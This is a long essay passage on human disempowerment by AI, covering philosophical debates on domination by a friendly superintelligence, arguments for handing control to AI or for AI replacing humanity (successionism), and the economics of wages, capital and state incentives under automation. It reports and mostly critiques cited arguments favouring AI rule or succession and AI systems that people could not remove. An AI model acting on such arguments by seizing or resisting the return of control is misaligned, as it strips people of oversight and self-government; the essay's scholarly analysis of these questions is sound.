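Resisting a loss of control makes sense only if the loss would be bad, and some people who build AI have accepted the prospect. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an employee of a large AI company predicts that a benevolent AI will rule a permanently disempowered humanity. He would prefer a different outcome, but he fears everyone's death more. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, writes that many people there see such rule as one of the better outcomes.

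The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people ruled by kind and competent machines would still be slaves. Others reply that such machines would govern better than people do, and successionists think the machines might deserve to take humanity's place.

### A kind master is still a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had gained control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said he would like that. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) replies that even a pampered pet can roam the house only because its owner allows it.

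Sparrow relies on an old idea of freedom, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive, that people are unfree if someone has power over them, even if that power is never used. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, and a slave whose master never gave an order was still a slave. People now often think they are free if nobody interferes with them. In Pettit's 1997 account, the power to interfere dominates people only if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces whoever holds it to respect the interests and opinions of those affected. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. The worker isn't free, because they speak only with the employer's permission.

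In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck breaks Sparrow's argument into four steps, which amount to this:

1. Freedom is something we ought to want.
2. Nobody who wants freedom should accept being dominated.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. So we should hope that no such machine ever exists.

Sparrow concentrates on the third line. He thinks people would not be free under a friendly AI even if it consulted them and did only what they asked. Citizens are free under a government only if it has to justify itself to them and they can remove it when it fails to. Nobody could remove a superintelligence that didn't want to go, so people's only protection would be its good will. An AI that never wanted to harm anyone would still be able to. To leave people free, it would have to be incapable of wanting to harm them, and Sparrow doubts that engineers could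 build such a machine or that it would count as a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistakes it made about people's interests.

Sparrow also applies Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. People who lived at a superintelligence's mercy would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider doing AI research at all, but he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

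### What if the master were God?

Luck tests the argument by replacing the AI with God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in people's lives at will, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal or vote God out. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks many people would find this hard to accept. He finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly AI, so he disputes the first premise. He thinks we should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could stop us from doing something terrible.

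Luck imagines a friendly AI that makes humanity rich and, despite its best efforts, decadent. To protect their luxury, people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. If the AI can't act against human interests, people destroy or subjugate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. Luck says the AI that stops them dominates people, and that it is the better of the two.

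The example does less damage to Sparrow's argument than it seems to. Republicans, as followers of this tradition call themselves, object to police only when nobody controls them. An AI might stop the attack without dominating anyone if it were enforcing a law against unprovoked war that people had passed and could amend. The hard case is a population so corrupt that it would repeal the law first. Then the aliens are safe only if the AI can overrule everybody, and Luck is surely right that the aliens' survival matters more than human freedom. But this supports only a veto over atrocities, which is much less than the power Sparrow fears. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

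Accepting a ruler that already exists is also different from choosing to create one. A religious believer, for example, can be glad that God exists and still think it reckless for a company to build a god. Luck thinks it would be suspect to wish that a wise and kind alien civilisation didn't exist just because it could overpower us. That may be true, but nobody chose to create those aliens, whereas people would be choosing to build superintelligent machines.

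### Parents, neighbours and states

Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have the enormous power they hold over small children. Removing it entirely would deprive children of good care and intimacy, which she thinks matter more than freedom from domination, so she asks only that parents dominate as little as they can. But children grow up, and courts can remove them from cruel parents before then. People would never match a superintelligence unless they changed themselves drastically.

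The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny raise a broader objection to Pettit. Any large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you if they all decided to. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free, and Sparrow has not identified a problem specific to AI.

Pettit answers that this confuses two kinds of possibility. Your neighbours might one day form a mob, but until they do, no one has the power to attack you as a mob would. You are dominated only when an existing person or organised group already has such power and knows it. The risk of a mob should worry you in proportion to how likely it is, but an existing master should worry you even if he is very unlikely to mistreat you.

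This answer protects Pettit's theory, but under that theory a single friendly superintelligence would still dominate people, because it wouldn't need to recruit anyone before it could interfere. Several rival systems, none of which could overpower people alone, would be more like the neighbours, at least while they had trouble combining. But Pettit also imagines someone entering a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him up. They dominate the newcomer before anyone speaks. AI systems that could count on one another's support would dominate people in the same way.

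States are a harder case for Pettit because they interfere with everyone all the time. He thinks citizens can still be free if they control the state together, through elections, courts, protest and laws that treat like cases alike. When the government builds a prison near someone's house, the system should give that person reason to see the decision as tough luck rather than the work of hostile officials. Few real states fully pass this test. To pass it, a superintelligence would have to accept control by the people it governed, shared equally enough to protect each of them.

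### Power that people could take back

A superintelligence that people could really dismiss would therefore dominate them little or not at all, but it would be hard to ensure that they really could dismiss it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares an AI with a limited mandate, which people must renew regularly and may suspend at any time, to an independent central bank. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor in public and appoint someone else. If one of these checks fails, the others may still work. With a superintelligence, the checks would tend to fail together, because each requires people to judge whether the system is doing well.

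The ancient Romans sometimes appointed a dictator, who held nearly unlimited power for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis and resigned within sixteen days. The system worked while dictators were only somewhat more powerful than their fellow citizens and had to live among them afterwards. A superintelligence would have no such reason to step down. However, the paper assumes a single AI, and accepts that several systems with different aims might check one another.

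People may have trouble taking power back from the system as well as judging it. Suppose a town uses an AI that writes excellent budgets, and can legally cancel the contract at any time. If nobody else can write a budget, and the schools would close while someone learned, the council will put up with almost anything before it cancels. Whether the residents could take their power back depends on facts outside the contract, such as whether the town still employs someone who understands its accounts.

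### The case for handing over

Sparrow's argument shows that people would lose something under a kind superintelligence, but not that they would be worse off overall. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that people may one day reasonably regard human decision-making as a risk, as they would if a ten-year-old were making the big decisions. He cares much less about who makes decisions than about whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted. In that sense, aligned AI could even increase people's control, just as a patient who wants to live has more control over the outcome if a good surgeon operates than if they operate on themselves.

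But the patient chose the surgeon. Kulveit replies under the post that Davidson has to specify whom the AI is aligned to. He also points out that Britain's tax authority still collects money in His Majesty's name, although the king no longer decides how much to collect or what to spend it on. AI might likewise act in the name of people who have no say in what it does.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a more ambitious case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written while visiting Davidson's institute, Forethought. AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because their designers can aim at virtue and evolution didn't. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with an age of superintelligence. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, such as torturing prisoners and oppressing people for their race or sex, and it would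 be suspicious if ours were the first to get everything right. Most future minds may also be digital, and if people stayed in charge and ignored those minds' interests, they could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future in which people keep control would have less than a tenth of the value of one run as a fair compromise between reasonable moral theories, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of a future run on the correct theory, if there is one. If both guesses are right, people in charge would waste more than 99% of the future's possible value. Someone who doesn't think that value adds up across vast numbers of minds in distant galaxies has little reason to accept these figures. Even so, a deal is possible in which people keep the solar system and leave the rest of the universe to the machines, since few people want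 anything from other galaxies.

The proposal requires that, before handing over, people have strong evidence that the AI is aligned, is good at philosophy, has stable preferences that are still open to argument, and has managed smaller things well, such as a company. Philosophers could judge whether it was better at philosophy than the best humans.

That last check is much weaker than it looks. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, philosophers can't agree on questions where nearly everything is at stake. Some think a huge population of barely happy people would be better than a small, very happy one, while others think it might be actively bad. They could recognise that an AI argued brilliantly without knowing whether it was right. If it then told humanity to do something that almost everyone found horrible, people couldn't tell whether its reasons were too deep for them to follow or it had made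 a mistake.

Bentham's Bulldog also compares the handover to electing representatives, but voters can remove representatives. Another suggestion is to give digital minds political rights, after which they would eventually outvote people. Being outvoted by fellow citizens isn't domination in Pettit's sense, provided everyone keeps the same protections. But a digital citizen could make a million copies of itself before an election unless a rule prevented it, and people would soon be too few to pass one. The case for handing over control is much stronger for decisions that people can check and reverse, like those involved in running a hospital, than for the permanent transfer Bentham's Bulldog has in mind.

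### What would be left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumed that the transfer had gone perfectly and that people had solved the problems of safety and government, then asked how they would fill their days. Losing their jobs, which he calls shallow redundancy, would be easier to deal with because people could turn to hobbies, families and learning. Deep redundancy begins when effort outside work becomes pointless too. A pill could keep people fitter than running does, and a machine could edit knowledge into their brains or choose presents that their friends would like better than the ones they chose themselves.

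Bostrom thinks a good deal would survive this. People could still feel pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty or understanding, and do things for their own sake. They could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Other purposes would come from their ties to other people and to traditions, such as keeping a promise to come in person, which no machine could do for them.

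This is a convincing answer to the fear that life would be empty, although Bostrom accepts that fewer purposes would come from real need. It doesn't answer Sparrow, because people who are content playing golf can still have a master. It also assumes that people would remain capable of running their own lives. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* asks whether people could stay self-determined in a world run by a superintelligence. A sceptic in the paper suggests that they would defer to it instead of developing their own skills. Controlling one's impulses is partly a skill, and people who never needed it might never learn it.

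### Successors

Successionists think a good future might not need people at all. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit our culture but not our bodies. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" as one reason some people aren't worried about AI, and cites the researcher Hugo de Garis as saying that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings.

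Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is probably the most eminent AI researcher to defend the succession of humanity by AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 he gave four reasons to expect it: no single authority speaks for humanity and could stop it, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He thinks it is up to us whether to regard these AIs as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. His four reasons bear only on whether succession will happen. Even if it is inevitable, that is no reason to hasten it, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die early.

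The view that AI should replace humanity now has an organised following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a private symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. When a former congressman there said he wanted AI to remain a tool, the symposium's organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, told him that most of the attendees disagreed. According to *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), Faggella believes that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

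It is hard to tell how many people agree with successionism, partly because the word covers different things. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres discusses a post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement, although he didn't say in the post what should happen to people afterwards. Torres also argues, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

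The strongest case for succession appeals to the feelings of most parents, who hope their children will surpass them and don't love an adopted child less for having different genes. If machines had deeper friendships, greater joys and better morals than ours, preferring ourselves because we are made of flesh would look like prejudice. Hanson had already likened people who recoil from emulated descendants to parents disowning a child, and he extended the point to AI in a 2023 essay for Quillette. He added that human descendants would come to differ from us anyway.

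But parents usually live alongside their children for decades and don't have to disappear to make room for them. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, who defends a moderate successionism, compares better minds to a better forest. The commenter would be elated to see such a forest exist and would let it replace some poorer ones, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable too. That seems right, and it supports living alongside such minds more than it supports making way for them.

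### Consent, consciousness and loyalty

Killing people to make room for machines would be murder, however wonderful the machines were. But humanity could also die out peacefully because people stopped having children. If everyone freely chose this, nobody could complain of force, but in practice some people would refuse. A majority can decide many things for a minority, but it can hardly decide that the minority's grandchildren should have no human world to live in. Successionists, who favor replacement by machines, can reply that no generation asks permission before changing the world for the next. That is true of roads and languages, but later generations can change those again, whereas extinction would leave no later human generation to reverse it.

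Even unanimous consent wouldn't make replacement good if the machines felt nothing. Bostrom fears that competition might favour machines without consciousness, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. Someone who maximises expected welfare could still favour replacement despite this doubt. If the machines would have a thousand times our welfare provided they were conscious, and there were a 10% chance that they were, their expected welfare would be a hundred times ours. But the same person should prefer to wait, because a mistake would leave nobody conscious in the universe. The stars will last for billions of years, so a century spent finding out would sacrifice very little welfare.

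Other critics would reject succession even if they were certain that the machines were conscious and good. *Why I am not a successionist* states this view most plainly. It favours a future in which our actual descendants spread more slowly across the planets, even if that future contained less total welfare. People evolved from apes much like chimpanzees, and few of us think those apes lost out. It would have been different if the chimpanzees had farmed llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over. The paper accepts a worthy successor as better than nothing only if human extinction is almost inevitable.

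In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar case, in which benevolent and fair-minded aliens study us and conclude that things would go better if they removed us. Williams thought that a person who weighed the aliens' case and sided with them had misunderstood something, and that the proper question was "Which side are you on?" An obvious objection is that racists make the same appeal. But loyalty to one's own kind is most objectionable when it leads people to harm others who already exist. Declining to build a successor harms nobody, because the successor does not exist yet. Once conscious machines exist, loyalty would no longer excuse ignoring their interests, though it might still excuse refusing to die for them.

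### When is a change of values a loss?

Hanson's point about human descendants raises a problem for anyone who fears losing human values. An English farmer from 1300 would be appalled by today's attitudes to religion, sex and authority, but we mostly regard the change as progress. If our descendants come to prefer machine rule, and are as pleased with it as we are with religious freedom, it isn't obvious why we should call it a loss.

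Asking our descendants can't settle whether rule or replacement by benevolent machines would be bad, because nearly every society approves of its own values. A population that had learned to love its master would approve of being ruled. Asking the ancestors is no better, since many slaveholders would have voted against abolition.

A more promising test is what people would endorse on reflection, if they knew the facts and had heard the arguments. Many slaveholders might have changed their minds if they had honestly listened to the people they enslaved. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to a person about to drink something poisonous, who already has a reason to refuse it if they would refuse it once they knew more. The example works because only the drinker's information changes, not their aim. When reflection changes the aim itself, it is less clear that the wiser self's judgment gives the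 present self a reason to act. Two honest people might also reach different conclusions because they heard the same arguments in a different order.

People can also approve each of a series of changes on reflection, yet reject the end result. Suppose each generation would accept 95% of the next generation's values, and that a value once lost never returns. After twenty generations, the first would accept only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its descendants' values. Gradual disempowerment could happen in the same way, with people approving each small transfer of control to AI but never the whole.

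Another approach is to judge the change by how it came about. One commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that the French court read Voltaire, despite his hostility to its privileges, because he was much wittier than its defenders. Some aristocrats were sincerely persuaded. The commenter hopes that AI writers competing freely would likewise persuade people to give up power only if that were right. But Voltaire's readers could answer him, and he couldn't write a different book for each of them. If a persuader could talk people into anything, the fact that it persuaded them is no evidence that its conclusion is true, even if it never lies.

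Beliefs can also spread because they are comforting. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, so people will readily accept ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This is a reason to be suspicious if successionism suddenly becomes popular, though it doesn't refute the idea. Judging an idea by how it took hold can mislead, however. Few people think less of abolition because slavery in the American South ended through a war.

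Hanson judges a culture by whether it can sustain itself. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) he argued that humanity used to have thousands of small cultures, and that war, famine and disease removed those with harmful habits. Today a few huge cultures share most of their values and change them quickly, and little removes their mistakes, so changes that feel like progress may be drift. His main evidence is falling birth rates. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations about an eighth remains. If nothing changes, he expects insular, fertile groups such as the Amish to replace today's dominant cultures.

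If Hanson is right, keeping AI out of power wouldn't preserve present values, because people are already losing them without AI's help. But survival, which is Hanson's test, is a poor guide to which values are worth keeping, since Carlsmith's locusts, which care only about expanding, would easily pass it.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people face a dilemma because human values are unstable. Either they lock in today's values for ever, which would be as terrible as if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs, or values will drift somewhere alien anyway, in which case it is better to let wise machines steer. This argument leaves out how values drift. When people's values change by themselves, dissenters can usually keep the old ways going, argue for them and sometimes win. Germany went from democracy to dictatorship and back within a lifetime, though only after losing a catastrophic war.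 If people can still argue, experiment and turn back, a mistaken change need not be permanent. Under machines that nobody could overrule, the same mistake would last until the machines noticed it.

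## Whether people would keep economic power without paid work

People who want to reverse a change need resources as well as arguments, and most people get their resources from paid work. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work. The rest goes mostly to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, says that capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries.

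If AI could do nearly all work, the share of national income paid to workers might fall close to zero. People could then keep their economic power only by owning the machines or by taxing those who owned them.

### Why wages could rise before they fall

So far, machines have mostly complemented labour, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, but a workshop owner with many spare hammers will pay well for another carpenter. This helps explain why wages rose as factory owners accumulated machines. A robot that can use a hammer by itself is a substitute for the carpenter, and its owner can keep adding robots without hiring anyone.

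The same technology can help workers at first and replace them later. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. The paper divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises each year, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, as in a hospital where faster diagnosis can't make up for a shortage of nurses.

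Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It increases output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes displaced workers into those tasks, which makes each hour of work on them less valuable.

Suppose an economy has four units of capital for every unit of labour, and machines can do a fraction *f* of the tasks. If tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, their formula gives output per worker as 1 / (*f*²/4 + (1 − *f*)²). The wage is (1 − *f*)² times the square of that output.

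| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages peak when machines can do a little over half the tasks. As that share rises from 60% to 80%, output grows by a quarter while wages fall by about 60%. At 80%, so few tasks require people that labour is no longer scarce, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn. Machines still can't do a fifth of the tasks at that point, so wages can collapse long before all jobs disappear.

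This calculation keeps the amount of capital fixed. In practice, high profits would lead owners to build more machines, which would make labour scarcer again and raise wages. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They simulated four scenarios, starting with a labour share of 66%. When machines took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output both grew by roughly 2% a year, much as they have over the past century. When machines could do everything within 20 years, wages rose slightly and then collapsed, although the economy eventually grew by 18% a year. When full automation took five years, wages collapsed after about three years. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automated many tasks but left a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapsed, then began to recover around the ninth year, once enough new capital had accumulated.

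The model can't be used to predict which of these futures to expect, because the speed of automation is an assumption. The 20-year and five-year cases come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The results also depend on shortages. If minerals or some other fixed resource accounted for a tenth of output, wages would peak after about ten years even with slow automation. But society could keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

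### An economy that wouldn't miss its workers

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a long run in which AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stop, from supplementary work, which people value but the economy can grow without. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while live music and hospitality may be supplementary. In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Much of the supplementary work may remain with people because computing power is more valuable in other uses.

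Wages don't fall to zero in this economy, because employing a worker saves the computing power needed to replace them. But the price of that computing power also limits pay. If a company could replace an accountant with $30,000 worth of computing a year, it wouldn't pay a human more than that. As computing power grew and the population didn't, labour's share of income would approach zero.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this is. He estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers, so computing power would have to double 16 or 17 times to match them. However, software might do a person's job with far less computing than a brain uses, so labour could lose its importance much sooner.

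Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as people used to and earn their old wages. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, find this much less certain. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose some of those gains. Restrepo accepts that the argument also fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce land or minerals. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work was worth.

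Even if Restrepo is right about pay, workers would lose most of their bargaining power. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, "the economy would collapse", but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." Musicians might earn more than they do now, but a musicians' strike, or even a general strike, would barely slow the economy. Higher wages wouldn't prevent this loss of implicit influence, which Kulveit and colleagues describe.

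Trammell and Patel also expect the labour share to approach zero. Their critic Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, considers this an extreme case. The title refers to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt the process. Albrecht argues that labour's share can reach zero only if people have no advantage in any task, or if investing in more machines remains profitable however many there are. The second condition is hard to meet because rapid progress makes machines obsolete. If an AI chip loses 30% of its value each year and investors want a 3% return, the chip must earn 33% a year to be worth buying. If returns fell below that level, investors would stop adding machines, and labour might keep 20% or 30% of income.

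Restrepo's model doesn't address this objection, because it assumes that computing power grows without limit. But a labour share of 20% would still be a drastic change, since owners of capital would receive four times as much as all workers together.

### The labour market in 2026

The labour share in the United States remains far above these levels, though it may be falling. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share has recently risen as high as 44% among businesses outside farming, but is lower and has changed less in the economy as a whole. We would expect capital's share to rise if machines were replacing workers, but higher profit margins could also raise it, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

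The best evidence that AI itself is reducing employment is about young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Companies can produce such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

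The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* had put the gap at 16%. The gap was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work rather than helping people do it. It remained when the researchers excluded technology companies and allowed for events that affected whole firms, so a slump in the technology industry is less likely to explain it. SIEPR, a Stanford economic research institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

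All these studies measure jobs, hiring or pay, so they provide little direct evidence about influence. They would count an experienced lawyer as employed even if she has lost some influence because she now approves whatever the AI drafts. A young programmer without a job has lost income but still has some influence through voting. The most worrying link between jobs and influence is that beginners' jobs train the people who later supervise others. If companies stop hiring beginners, few people may be able to check the AI's work in 20 years, as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

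### How large a tax would be needed?

Even if most wages disappeared, taxing capital could restore ordinary people's share of income. In a hypothetical country with an income of 100, wages make up 60 and capital income 40. The poorer half of the population receives 20% of the wages and 2.5% of the capital income, or 13 in total. AI then doubles the country's income and reduces the labour share to 10%, while each group's portion of wages and capital income stays the same. The poorer half's share of total income falls from 13% to about 4%. If the government then taxes capital income at 10% and gives all the revenue to the poorer half, their share returns to about 13%.

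| | Before AI | After AI, no new tax | After AI, 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Poorer half's wages | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Poorer half's capital income after tax | 1 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Tax revenue paid to the poorer half | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Poorer half's total | 13 | 8.5 | 26.05 |
| Poorer half's share | 13% | 4.25% | 13% |

Without the tax, the poorer half becomes about a third poorer in a country that is twice as rich. With the tax, their income doubles along with everyone else's. A tax of about 2.6% would restore their original income of 13, but not their original share. If the government paid everyone the same amount instead of giving all the money to the poorer half, it would need a rate of about 20% to restore their original share.

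American wealth is distributed roughly as unequally as the example assumes, and stock ownership is more unequal still. Trammell and Patel report that the poorest half of households own 1% of publicly traded stock, while the richest 1% own 54%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Poorer households also hold much of their wealth in their homes, which will probably gain less from AI than companies will. If the poorer half in the example received only 1% of capital income, they would be left with 5.8 instead of 8.5. But the tax needed to restore their share would rise only from about 10% to about 11%.

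Albrecht objects that taxes on capital can hurt workers. If investors get a lower return after tax, they build fewer machines, the economy produces less and wages fall. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it is much weaker in the example, where the poorer half receives 4 in wages and 18 from the tax. If they kept a 13% share, the tax would have to shrink the economy by about two-thirds before they were worse off than without it.

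Stopping investors from moving abroad is harder. Trammell and Patel imagine someone with equal investments in two countries who responds to a tax in one by putting all new profits into the other. At a 5% return, the investor would have twice as much in the untaxed country after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take no more than a year. A national tax would also do nothing for people in poor countries, whose economies have been catching up by using their plentiful labour more productively. Natural resources couldn't easily replace that labour, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income.

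A 10% tax is not large by present standards, since the US federal tax on company profits is 21%. But that revenue already pays for other things, and governments would also have to replace what they now raise by taxing wages. The difficulty is political, because countries would have to agree not to undercut one another's tax rates, and governments would have to keep collecting the tax from rich owners on behalf of people whose work was no longer needed.

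### Who would own the machines?

The example assumes that people own all the capital, as Davidson expects. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that AI could invest people's money for them, much as venture capitalists do now. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition would keep wages low, because companies can make more copies of a software worker. The systems would spend nearly everything they earned on the computers they ran on, leaving little to save. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that companies also face fierce competition, yet some earn more than they spend and gain lasting advantages. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but thought they might come close.

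*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) is much less optimistic, and uses the same example as Duvenaud, the landed aristocracy. The aristocrats fell behind because the fastest growth came from factories, railways and mines. Many founders began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little of the aristocrats' money. The landowners might have kept up by selling their estates and buying a share of every new business, but nobody could do that. Investors still cannot do it today, since even an index fund of all the large listed companies misses most start-ups.

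Even small losses would add up. If people lost 1% of their share of the world's capital in each round of investment, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds. At 10% per round, they would have less than half after seven. Faster growth would also shorten each round. Beren thinks people might still become much richer in absolute terms.

But the wealth that aristocrats missed out on went to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, the new wealth would have to go to AI systems. Beren expects independent AI agents to accumulate money because the people who finance them can't judge exactly how much profit each could hand over. This assumes that the agents can keep what they earn. A company that owns its AI doesn't have to bargain with it over the profits. Beren accepts that there is little direct economic reason to build independent agents instead of obedient ones, though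 companies might gradually give their agents more autonomy.

Competition doesn't seem to require AI to own anything. Davidson points out that people can compete by letting an AI make as much money as possible without asking permission. A company owned by an AI would have no obvious advantage over one whose human owner never interfered. AI systems might still acquire property if people grew attached to them and gave them legal rights, but that would be a political choice.

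Competition could, however, concentrate ownership among a few people. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied to Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI adviser was. Another reader pointed out that these investment rules would exclude AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded, it seems correctly, that the rules favour rich humans over other humans. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, but founders and early investors often make much of the profit before ordinary people can buy in.

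Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return, so inequality would stay at today's level. Trammell and Patel expect it to grow, because rich people save more of their income and can invest in private companies, which now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. A fortune that grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's wealth doubles in relative size every 35 years.

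People might also keep their property but lose control of it. Shareholders already have little power over managers who know the business better than they do, and Beren expects AI managers to widen that gap. Suppose a retired teacher's pension fund owns a company whose AI puts nine-tenths of the profits into new data centres every year. The AI may be making her rich, or it may be expanding the company for no purpose she would recognise. If neither she nor the fund can tell which, she has little control over the company, even though no AI owns any of it.

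Davidson thinks ownership would fail in this way only if the AI were seriously misaligned. An adviser that was loyal to the teacher and understood the company could tell her when to demand a larger dividend, but she would also need a way to enforce the demand. Kulveit replied that property rights seem secure in countries like Britain and the United States because the state protects them. Davidson answered that people already depend on the state for this. They do, but most of them can also earn a living. If a government confiscated a nurse's savings today, she could still go to work and could join a strike to get them back, but she could do neither if nobody needed nurses.

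## Whether states would serve citizens they no longer need

People who live on dividends or state payments need a government that protects their property and keeps paying them. Kulveit and colleagues hypothesize that governments grant rights and services because they need citizens' taxes, work and military service, and will grant less as this need declines. The hypothesis has a mild version, in which rights would only become less secure, and a stronger one, in which most people would eventually lose them.

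Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine defend something close to the stronger version in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from April 2025. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power by voting or rebelling. A government that builds schools and honest courts gets some of the cost back, because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did the work, this return would disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would gain nothing by funding the school.

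The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to govern their people badly. Many are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from rents such as oil income rather than from taxing their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it wouldn't run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. They present this as the default outcome. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also describes AI breaking democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

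AI might make governments poorer before it makes them rich. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so in the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a fall in labour's share of income widens their deficits unless public services shrink as a share of the economy. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, and want governments to adopt it before they lose their incentive to help citizens. The tax could raise a lot of money, but it would make the state's income more like an oil state's. The state would still have some interest in households having money to spend, because only final customers would pay the surcharge.

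### What oil did to democracy

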